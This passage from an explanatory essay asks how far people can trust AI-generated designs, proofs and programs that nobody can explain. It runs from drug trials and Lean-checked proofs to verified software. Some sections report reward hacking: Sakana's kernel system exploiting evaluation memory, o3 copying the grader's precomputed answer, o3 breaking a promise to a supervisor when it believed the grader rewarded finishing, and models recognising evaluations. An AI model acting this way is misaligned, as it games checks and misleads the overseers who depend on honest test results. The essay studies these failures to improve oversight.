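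After all this, she would still not know whether a better layout exists, but that hardly matters if this one meets the specification. She would also not know how the filter will behave after ten years, or beside a circuit that nobody included in the simulation. Engineers would not know some of these things about a conventional filter either, but they have used many similar ones and know their usual faults. She could reasonably accept the machine-designed filter for a phone, where a fault means a dropped call, and ask for much longer trials before using it in a car's radar.

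### Medicines

Nobody can simulate a patient as accurately as engineers can simulate a metal filter. A program may predict that a molecule will block a particular protein, but people still have to take the drug before anyone knows whether it helps them. AI-designed drugs therefore go through the same trials as any others. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual stages, with the Food and Drug Administration's figures for how many drugs pass each one:

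| Phase | People | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 25–30% |

Multiplying these figures shows that only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. By October 2026, the agency had not approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. One earlier candidate had failed in Phase 1 and another in Phase 2.

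Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the clearest cases of AI design, because AI helped choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase 2 trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Insilico and its collaborators randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, mainly to study safety. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on the placebo.

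That is encouraging, but the groups were very small. The published margins of error imply a 95 percent interval for the difference from roughly 10 millilitres in favour of the placebo to 250 in favour of the drug. The arrhythmia drugs also improved a measurement before a larger trial showed that they killed people, so doctors need to know whether rentosertib helps patients live longer or stay well longer.

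Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. In late 2025 its maker, Takeda, reported that the drug had beaten both a placebo and an older pill in two Phase 3 trials. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that it also did better than Sotyktu, a competing drug, which is a harder test than a placebo because Sotyktu already works. Both drugs block TYK2, an enzyme that passes on signals in the immune system, so doctors already had a good idea of how zasocitinib works. The Food and Drug Administration should decide on it in early 2027.

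People disagree about whether to call zasocitinib an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do. Trials measure a molecule's effects on patients regardless of how it was found, so the label doesn't change their results. But so few candidates are this far along that counting or excluding zasocitinib could change conclusions about whether AI raises a drug's chances of success.

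## Proofs and programs that people have not followed

A computer can check whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. People can therefore accept a proof that nobody has followed from beginning to end, without the trials that a new drug needs. Masons and physicians had no comparable method and judged their techniques mostly by results.

### How a proof checker works

*Formal verification* is a computer check that a proof or program satisfies a *specification*, an exact statement of what it must achieve. For a proof, the specification is the theorem. The method goes back to a definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago, which Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, sets out. Hilbert treated a proof as a list of statements. Each must either be an axiom, which people accept without proof, or follow from two earlier statements: from "A" and "if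 A, then B", we may conclude B. For example:

1. 12 is divisible by 4.
2. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even.
3. 12 is even.

A program can check line 3 by comparing it with lines 1 and 2, without using the meaning of "even", and it can check the ten-millionth line the same way.

Mathematicians rarely wrote such proofs because they are far too long. Proof assistants make them practical, and the most popular one is Lean. Somebody writes the proof as code, Lean expands it into small steps in a logic richer than Hilbert's, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If an AI model writes nonsense, the kernel should reject it, so users don't need to trust whoever wrote a proof, just as an assayer didn't need to trust the goldsmith.

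They do have to trust the kernel, which must never accept a false statement. Even one mistake is serious, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose a faulty kernel accepts both "A" and "not A". If A is true, then "A or B" is true, whatever B is. Since "not A" rules out A, B must be true, even if B is "1 = 2".

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found an exception. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Kumar's proof passed two independently written proof checkers, Lean and nanoda, but was wrong. Because of a bug, Lean's kernel had skipped part of its check on certain complicated definitions. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness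 bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' account that they had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of the bug.

According to release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar's proof exploited one bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. Separate checkers can also share a flaw, which is apparently why nanoda and Lean's kernel accepted the same bogus proof in another case Lean describes. The September release notes from Lean (2026) list three more kernel bugs, which the developers found by having AI attack the software. A checked proof is more trustworthy if several different checkers have accepted it and people have kept trying to break those checkers.

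### Why people must still read the statement

Even a perfect kernel can accept a proof of a statement that isn't the one people had in mind. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another must always give a natural number, so Lean gives 0 where the answer would be negative, as in 1 − 2 = 0.

Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that no withdrawal can take an account below zero. A programmer writes *b* for the balance and *w* for the withdrawal, both natural numbers, and asks Lean to prove:

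*b* − *w* ≥ 0

Lean accepts a proof at once, because no natural number is below zero. But the guarantee is worthless. A customer with £1 can withdraw £2, the formula gives a new balance of £0, and the bank is a pound short. A better statement is that the new balance plus the withdrawal equals the old balance:

(*b* − *w*) + *w* = *b*

With *b* = 1 and *w* = 2, the left side is 0 + 2 = 2, but the right side is 1. Lean can't prove this statement until the programmer adds the condition that *w* is no larger than *b*, which the bank forgot to require.

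AI models sometimes find such gaps by themselves. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs for using a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. A program can search for that placeholder, but a misleading definition is harder to catch because somebody has to know what it should mean.

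Reading the definitions is still much less work than reading the proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem that underlies a major result in quantum computing. The human team and one of the theorem's original authors then read the main statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic terms. They relied on Lean's kernel to check the steps of the proof.

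### A checked proof of a different argument

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The proof consisted of a written paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that in places the code proves different intermediate results from the written paper, using different arguments.

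They first show how this can happen, using the school-level theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The factoring is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², neither of which is negative when *x* is at least −1. The kernel accepted this proof, so the theorem is true, but the argument they had submitted is still wrong.

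When a model has to produce code that Lean will accept, it keeps revising until it succeeds. It has to replace any faulty step in the written proof, and it may also replace a sound step with an easier one. In one part of the Navier–Stokes paper, the written proof bounds the derivatives (rates of change) of a solution using four more derivatives of the input, while the Lean code needs five. The weaker bound was evidently enough, since Lean accepted the final theorem.

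Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in another problem is relying on a step that Lean never checked. AI may help to find such mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about this bound, it identified the mismatch in under four minutes, though they still had to compare the paper and the code by hand.

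### From 722 manuscripts to the Riemann hypothesis

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, reports that the models worked for an average of three hours on each result. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who found that the code did not contain the paper's main theorem in about 38 of 290 cases. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean had checked every main theorem, but a reader who assumed so would have been wrong in about 13 percent of the cases Buzzard counted.

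OpenAI later retracted three papers because of a sign error. Buzzard notes on his Xena blog that none of them had Lean code (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, a solver must choose true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Computer scientists had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The machine-checked proof gave people good reason to accept the result before they had an easier explanation.

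The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take a long time to explain. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays close to its predicted value. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. Alpöge also had prose versions, but they came to more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day and 250 working days a year, one mathematician would need more than 50 years to read them.

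The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. They used four questions that Buzzard had published the week before. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their answers:

| Question | What could go wrong | How they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Lean proves something other than the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already examined the statement, which was part of Mathlib |
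| Does the code compile? | Files are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Somebody has altered a definition to make the theorem easy | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug, as the Collatz "disproof" did | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

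Mathlib's statement protected best against a misleading specification. It predated the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof succeed.

On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, posted a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. He had written the 940-page draft without AI and people could read it, but an expert's months of careful reading had not settled whether it was correct. Readers using AI models reported problems in it about eight hours after he posted it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The proof Alpöge announced, which nobody could read, had passed every check within a day.

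An unfamiliar proof can be short. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model had found the argument, Anthropic's researchers had confirmed it, and a formal version had passed computer checkers. The paper is short enough for mathematicians to check the argument themselves as well as rely on the software.

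### Whether a proof has to be understood

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, criticise it and use it in their own work. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's manuscripts. They say that an unreadable machine proof is not really a proof, and that releasing hundreds of them at once wastes the limited attention of the people who would have to read them.

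They doubt that anyone can get the formal statements right without long debate. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Mathematicians needed about a century to work out which solids the formula covers.

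The history of Euler's formula shows that definitions matter, but it is weak evidence against proof checkers. The people who accepted the formula had followed Euler's argument, and the loose definition of a solid still misled them. To use a checker, somebody would have had to define a solid exactly, and the checker would have rejected the proof if that definition included solids shaped like picture frames.

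DeMillo and Lipton also argue that a checker only moves the need for trust, since its users must still trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. The kernel bugs of 2026 support this argument. However, the Riemann proof passed checkers written in several programming languages, and two of those checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Some program had to check those formal proofs too, so some trust is still needed. But an error would have to get past all the checkers, which makes the case for the theorem very strong.

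Their best objection is that even a correct proof is of little use if people can't learn from it. Mathematicians read proofs partly to find methods they can apply elsewhere. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) provides some evidence that machine proofs are poorly organised for this. It compares 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. Intermediate claims lengthened 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13 percent of Mathlib's. Like the useless pixels in a machine-designed filter, these claims remain because the acceptance test doesn't penalise them.

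Still, DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they say that a manuscript students can't learn from has "effectively zero" usefulness. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's code includes that version. A programmer can now rely on Miller's test without understanding any of the proof, much as a surgeon could rely on ether without knowing how it worked.

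The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a traditional proof lets a reader see for herself that a theorem is true, whereas a reader who relies on Lean has to take somebody's word for it. They concede that mathematicians already trust one another outside their own fields, and that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Friedman largely agrees with them about what is missing. He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but he calls this an appeal to authority and says he doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied them.

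The disagreement is therefore more about what mathematicians want from a proof than about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. People who need only the result can use it now, but those who want to extend it will have to wait for an explanation, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects to take years.

### How institutions responded

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because, its committee said, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. By November 2026 the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice the 800 or so that recent editions received.

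DeMillo and Lipton propose a similar test, in which an AI company sends somebody to an American Mathematical Society meeting to present one result and answer questions. A video is a weaker test than live questions because an author can rehearse it. Both tests show whether at least one person can explain the proof, which a proof checker can't show, but neither shows that the proof is correct.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, has an older rule for computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems. Referees check the human part as usual, and an interested reader must be able to confirm that the code does what its authors claim. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that under this rule, people would still have to referee the 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. It is less clear how the rule would apply to Alpöge's proof, which has almost no human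 part.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Before awarding it, the institute requires formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). The delay does little harm, because people can use the theorem before the prize is awarded.

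### Software that nobody has read

The same method works for programs. Somebody states what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms that it does so for every input. Testing can't cover them all, since even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible inputs.

Huxiu reports that Claude wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on it because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That reason would hold even if nobody had ever read the code. They also ran other people's checkers, so a mistake in con-leche alone would not have misled them. Nobody can have read all 17 million lines of Alpöge's own library before the communities accepted it. At one line a second, that would take 197 days without a break.

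Con-leche's specification is unusually short, but it still omits the requirement that the program accept correct proofs. A program that rejected every proof would satisfy the specification, because it would never accept a false one. Users would notice this fault immediately, but they might miss a similar gap in the specification of a more complicated program.

Even sorting a list requires a specification with several parts. If it says only that the output must be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The programmer can add that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This ensures that every answer is correct, but a program could still sort the list by trying every possible order. For 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and at a billion a second the program could take 77 years. The specification therefore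 also needs a time limit, and perhaps a memory limit.

A conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis is easier to state than the requirements for a program. It uses definitions that mathematicians have shared for generations, and it doesn't have to cover speed or security. A program has to cope with careless users, hostile files and faulty networks, and the owners may change their minds about what they want from it.

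A verified program also runs on other software and on a physical machine, which the specification may not cover. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a 156-byte ZIP file that caused a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The file was labelled as containing 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of data. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, but the computer's numbers restart from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the total came out as 23. The runtime set aside 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. A proof about the program that opens the file would not have prevented this, because the error was in the runtime.

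Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in computer processors, because the processors did not behave as people had modelled them. A programmer can prove a program safe only under the conditions somebody has thought to include, and may miss one that matters, as a steelmaker who didn't know about phosphorus would.

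A company that asks an AI model for a payroll program would face most of these difficulties. The specification would have to cover tax rules, part-time staff, overpayments and people who leave mid-month. If the model writes the specification too, somebody at the company still has to read it, and any line might contain an easily missed subtraction that turns a debt into zero. The company could reasonably ask for formal proofs of the parts that are easy to state, such as the tax formula. For the rest, it could run the new program alongside the old one for several months and investigate every payslip that differs.

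## Where the historical methods fail for AI designs

A company that runs a new payroll program beside the old one is taking the same precaution as a swordsmith who keeps an old ingot to forge next to a new one. Such precedents suggest an argument for accepting AI designs that nobody can explain:

1. People have safely relied on many techniques they could not explain.
2. They did so by testing them.
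3. Overseers can test AI designs in the same ways.
4. Therefore overseers do not need an explanation.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, similarly argues that people can trust an AI system if they can run it whenever they like, on any input, and see how it behaves. In this view, understanding its inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients check their pulse after getting a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust it. Shen concedes that understanding a system's inner workings can reduce the testing needed, and that it helps when people can't say exactly what they want from the system.

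The first two premises are true of assayed gold, ether and Durand's propellers, though people also relied on bloodletting and boilers that killed thousands. The third premise is more doubtful because AI designs and the models that produce them differ from ore and medicines in ways that affect what a test can show.

### Designs that exploit the test

A search program keeps whatever scores best, so if a useless design can get a high score, the search may well find it. By contrast, phosphorus makes steel brittle whether or not anyone tests the steel, and bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug do not do so in order to affect the drug's trial.

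In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. Language models proposed new versions of a kernel, and an evaluation program checked their answers and timed them. Sakana said the results were 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code, but outsiders could not reproduce this. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

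Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how an exploit of this kind can work. The evaluation program calculates the right answer and leaves it in the chip's memory. The kernel then does nothing, which makes it very fast. When the evaluation program reads the kernel's answer, it reads the same part of the memory, which still holds the program's own answer.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an equally blatant case. OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast kernel, but its code searched the running program for the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that.

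Badly designed tasks make this easier. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel tasks, included some whose answer was the same for every input. For example, a task might turn four numbers into shares that add up to 1 and then average the shares. The average is always 0.25, so a kernel can return 0.25 without reading the numbers. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Sakana, reports results from a similar system on 200 of the tasks. Its kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as the standard code, but only 1.49 times as fast when the flawed tasks were left out.

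A flawed test is much more dangerous in a large search than when a goldsmith brings in ten rings a week to be assayed, because the search gives the test far more chances to go wrong. Suppose a program tries a million designs, of which ten do what the engineers want and a hundred exploit a flaw in the test. All 110 pass, so 91 percent of the passing designs are worthless. If the worthless ones also score higher, as a kernel that does nothing will when scored on speed, the program will choose one of them.

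Assayers also faced cheats, and guarded against them by choosing their own samples and keeping the standard out of the maker's hands. They knew the usual tricks, such as adding copper, which they could test for. But Sakana's engineers had not foreseen the memory exploit, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that after it closed known loopholes, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect.

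Overseers can still copy the assayers by keeping some tests out of the search, but this works only if they keep the results out too. If engineers reject a design for failing a hidden test and then adjust the search until a design passes, that test has become part of the search.

Engineers can also check a design against a theoretical limit that the design cannot change. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows, takes about 137 billion operations by the usual method. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so the job needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a kernel seems to finish sooner, something is wrong. An engineer can apply this check without understanding the kernel, but it misses any false result that stays within the limit.

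### Models that try to please the grader

The models that write programs and propose designs have also gone through a similar process. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The results look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

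In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a way to tell these apart (Højmark, Scheurer et al., *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They used versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that a grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.

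Both copies then got a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish without it. The table shows how often they broke the promise, in about 300 trials for each figure:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

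The later version already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time before it received any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Documents stating that the grader rewarded honesty made this version mostly honest. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

The researchers checked whether the model had just become more obedient to everyone. In tests about programming style, they set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leaders, and the gap changed comparatively little during training. They also tried the method on models they had trained to favour one party, and it identified the right party. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, but weaker evidence about the models people use, which have had safety training.

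An overseer who tested the later version while it believed that honesty earned a high score would see it keep its promise about nine times in ten, but she could not tell from this how it would behave when it believed something else. Recent models also show signs of recognising evaluations more often. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this of OpenAI's newest in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

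This problem mainly affects work in which the model can predict how people will judge it. A metal filter has no way to detect that it is being tested, but a program can detect a test and behave differently, and a plan can leave out whatever its reader would object to.

### Faults that appear after millions of copies

When the choir at Beauvais fell, other cathedrals stayed up, but a fault in a widely used program can affect everyone who depends on it. Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* describes a routine 2012 software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland that left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. One man stayed in jail over a weekend because he could not pay his bail. Zittrain also discusses Boeing's 737 Max 8, whose software could push the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. After two crashes, airlines around the world had to stop flying it.

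Neither of these cases involved AI, and older techniques also sometimes failed across wide areas. Doctors bled patients on several continents, and the British navy switched its whole fleet from lemons to limes. Modern techniques differ mainly in how fast they can spread. A medical practice took decades to spread, while a company can update a program on a hundred million phones in a week.

Wide use reveals rare faults quickly, because a million copies that each run for an hour provide a million hours of experience. But none of those copies is more than an hour old, so they cannot reveal a fault that takes two years to develop. If a company tries a program on a thousand phones for a month and then releases it to a hundred million, all of those phones will have been running it for nearly two years before anyone sees the fault.

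Engineers sometimes speed up ageing, for example by running a chip in an oven. To convert hours in the oven into years in a phone, they need a theory of how chips age. The overseer is then in a position like that of Hansson's engineer, who had two months of test results in acid and needed a part that would last twenty years.

AI models and their designs also change often. If a company replaces a program every month, no version will have more than a month of use behind it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) asks how people would know that AI systems were still reliable if they stopped checking them, since a system may perform differently after an update or on a new subject. Idrissi recommends continuing independent audits to find errors and to keep the evidence for trust up to date.

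### Who pays when a design fails

Gaius Blossius, the contractor at Puteoli, had to pledge land before he built his wall. An AI model has no land or livelihood to lose, so any liability has to fall on people or companies. Its developers can give it low scores for bad work during training, but Højmark and colleagues warn that this may change only the model's beliefs about what graders reward.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests treating people who use autonomous AI systems in medicine and war like the handlers of working dogs. A handler cannot explain everything a dog does, but she trains with it, learns when to rely on it, and answers for what it does. Wood argues that this would make clear who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

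Comparing a person who uses an AI system to a dog handler is useful because it doesn't let the person avoid responsibility by saying they don't know how the system works. However, a handler may work with the same dog for years, while a developer can replace a model overnight. Holding a nurse responsible for a change that nobody told her about would be unfair and probably not very effective.

Liability also has a deeper weakness when nobody knows why an AI design works. The magistrates at Puteoli could influence Blossius by threatening him with financial loss because he knew how much lime he was putting in the mortar. The developer of an AI design may have no comparable knowledge to act on. Heavy damages would still give the developer good reason to test more, keep records, and reveal how many designs the search tried and which tests it used. Overseers can't easily find out these things, so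 developers should probably bear much of the liability for hidden faults. Users are better placed to answer for using a design in conditions nobody tested.

The maker's wealth limits what liability can do, as it did at Fidenae. Suppose a company worth £10 million sells a design with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £10 billion of harm. The average harm is £10 million, but the company's average loss is only £10,000, because it can lose no more than it owns. If it cared only about money, it would not spend £100,000 to remove the danger.

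Compulsory insurance would help, because a large insurer can pay more than a small company and has its own reasons to inspect. But boiler insurers could learn from hundreds of past explosions and from measurements of iron's strength. An insurer of a new kind of AI design may have no past failures to count and no theory for estimating them, so it might refuse to insure the design or set a price that is little better than a guess.

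### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

If people can't keep up with the number of AI designs, they can have other AI models review the designs. Idrissi gives promising arguments to two or three models, asks them to find what is wrong, and then reads the arguments himself. He finds their objections useful but does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are correlated.

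Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20 percent of faults. If they miss faults independently, all three will miss only 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8 percent, of faults. But if half of the faults each one misses are ones that none of them can see, at least 10 percent of all faults will get past all three. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spots would not bring that share below 10 percent. Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in programs that people had written separately, and models that learned from much of the same text may well share more blind spots than those programmers did.

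AI reviewers are most useful when a different kind of test follows. Lange and colleagues used language models to screen kernels before running them on real chips. The best reviewers judged between 73 and 82 percent of kernels correctly, depending on the kind of fault, though the researchers had tuned each one on only 30 kernels. Mistakes at that rate are tolerable in a first screening, because a kernel that gives wrong answers will still fail when it runs on the chip.

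Research proposals have no such test. This is a concern for AI safety because some researchers hope to have AI do much of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers this an especially important use of AI and examines how it could fail. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such work. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written proposals alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

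The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Someone tossing a coin for each pair would reach at least 60 percent about 4 percent of the time, and because the test included many models, the best one probably had some luck.

That figure makes the humans look better than they are, because it covers only pairs on which somebody felt sure. Before discussion and without this filtering, the estimated agreement was 53 percent, barely better than chance. Some disagreements came from misreading, but others were about how well a method would work. The scores also measure agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. An overseer who replaced the AI reviewer with an expert would get better judgments but still couldn't rely on them.

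A model's verdict can also depend heavily on the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, Qwen3.5-27B recognised 92 percent of the sound proposals but only 37 percent of the unsound ones. With an "aggressive" prompt, it recognised 92 percent of the unsound proposals but only 30 percent of the sound ones. The average of the two rates fell from 64 to 61 percent, so the aggressive prompt made the model stricter but no better at telling the proposals apart.

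### A designer made by trial and error

The people who build AI models cannot fully explain them either. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi accepted an award at a leading machine learning conference for a paper he and Ben Recht had written years earlier. In his speech, he said machine learning had become alchemy, because researchers relied on tricks that worked well but they barely understood. Synced (2017) reports that Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, answered the next day.

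LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He said that attacking researchers because theory had not caught up was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", two founders of thermodynamics. He also thought such attacks were dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked well.

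In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up progress. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about small parts of a system, rather than more mathematics for its own sake. These would help newcomers learn what experts had picked up by building many models. Smeaton's work on the steam engine and Durand's on propellers were similar, and neither man waited for a complete theory.

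LeCun was right that abandoning neural networks for lack of a theory held back research. But his examples support using unexplained inventions more than trusting them. Engineers built steam engines before thermodynamics, with some help from the physics of air pressure, and boilers went on exploding while people argued about the cause. He and Rahimi were also discussing how to do research, where a failed experiment usually does little harm, rather than which systems to put in charge of something dangerous.

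Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before it had a modern theory to alchemy. People called one early cipher unbreakable for about three centuries before others broke it. A cipher's long record is weaker evidence than a telescope's, because it may only mean that no capable opponent has tried to break the cipher. A telescope that has worked for three centuries will probably keep working, since nobody is looking for a star that makes it fail.

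AI models can have opponents too. Zittrain describes how students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat too slightly for people to notice, yet Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a model turtle so that the system classified it as a rifle from every angle. Ordinary photographs would rarely have revealed these weaknesses.

Zittrain says people build up "intellectual debt" when they use answers without knowing why the answers are right. Taking on this debt can be sensible, and researchers sometimes find the explanation later, as they largely did with aspirin. But people can't predict how an unexplained system will handle unusual situations. They also build models into larger systems and may then forget about them while the training data goes out of date.

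Sometimes nobody understands an AI-generated design, and nobody fully understands the model that produced it either. Not understanding the model matters much more if the overseer relies on the model's record instead of testing the design. An engineer who measures a filter across its whole range of frequencies doesn't need to know how the program that designed it works. Someone who accepts a model's hundredth program because the first 99 were good is assuming that the hundredth task is similar to the others, and without understanding the model he can't tell which differences matter. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes between ensuring that a system performs reliably and understanding it scientifically. People can sometimes ensure reliability without scientific understanding, but only for conditions that resemble their tests.

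### Whether checking is easier than inventing

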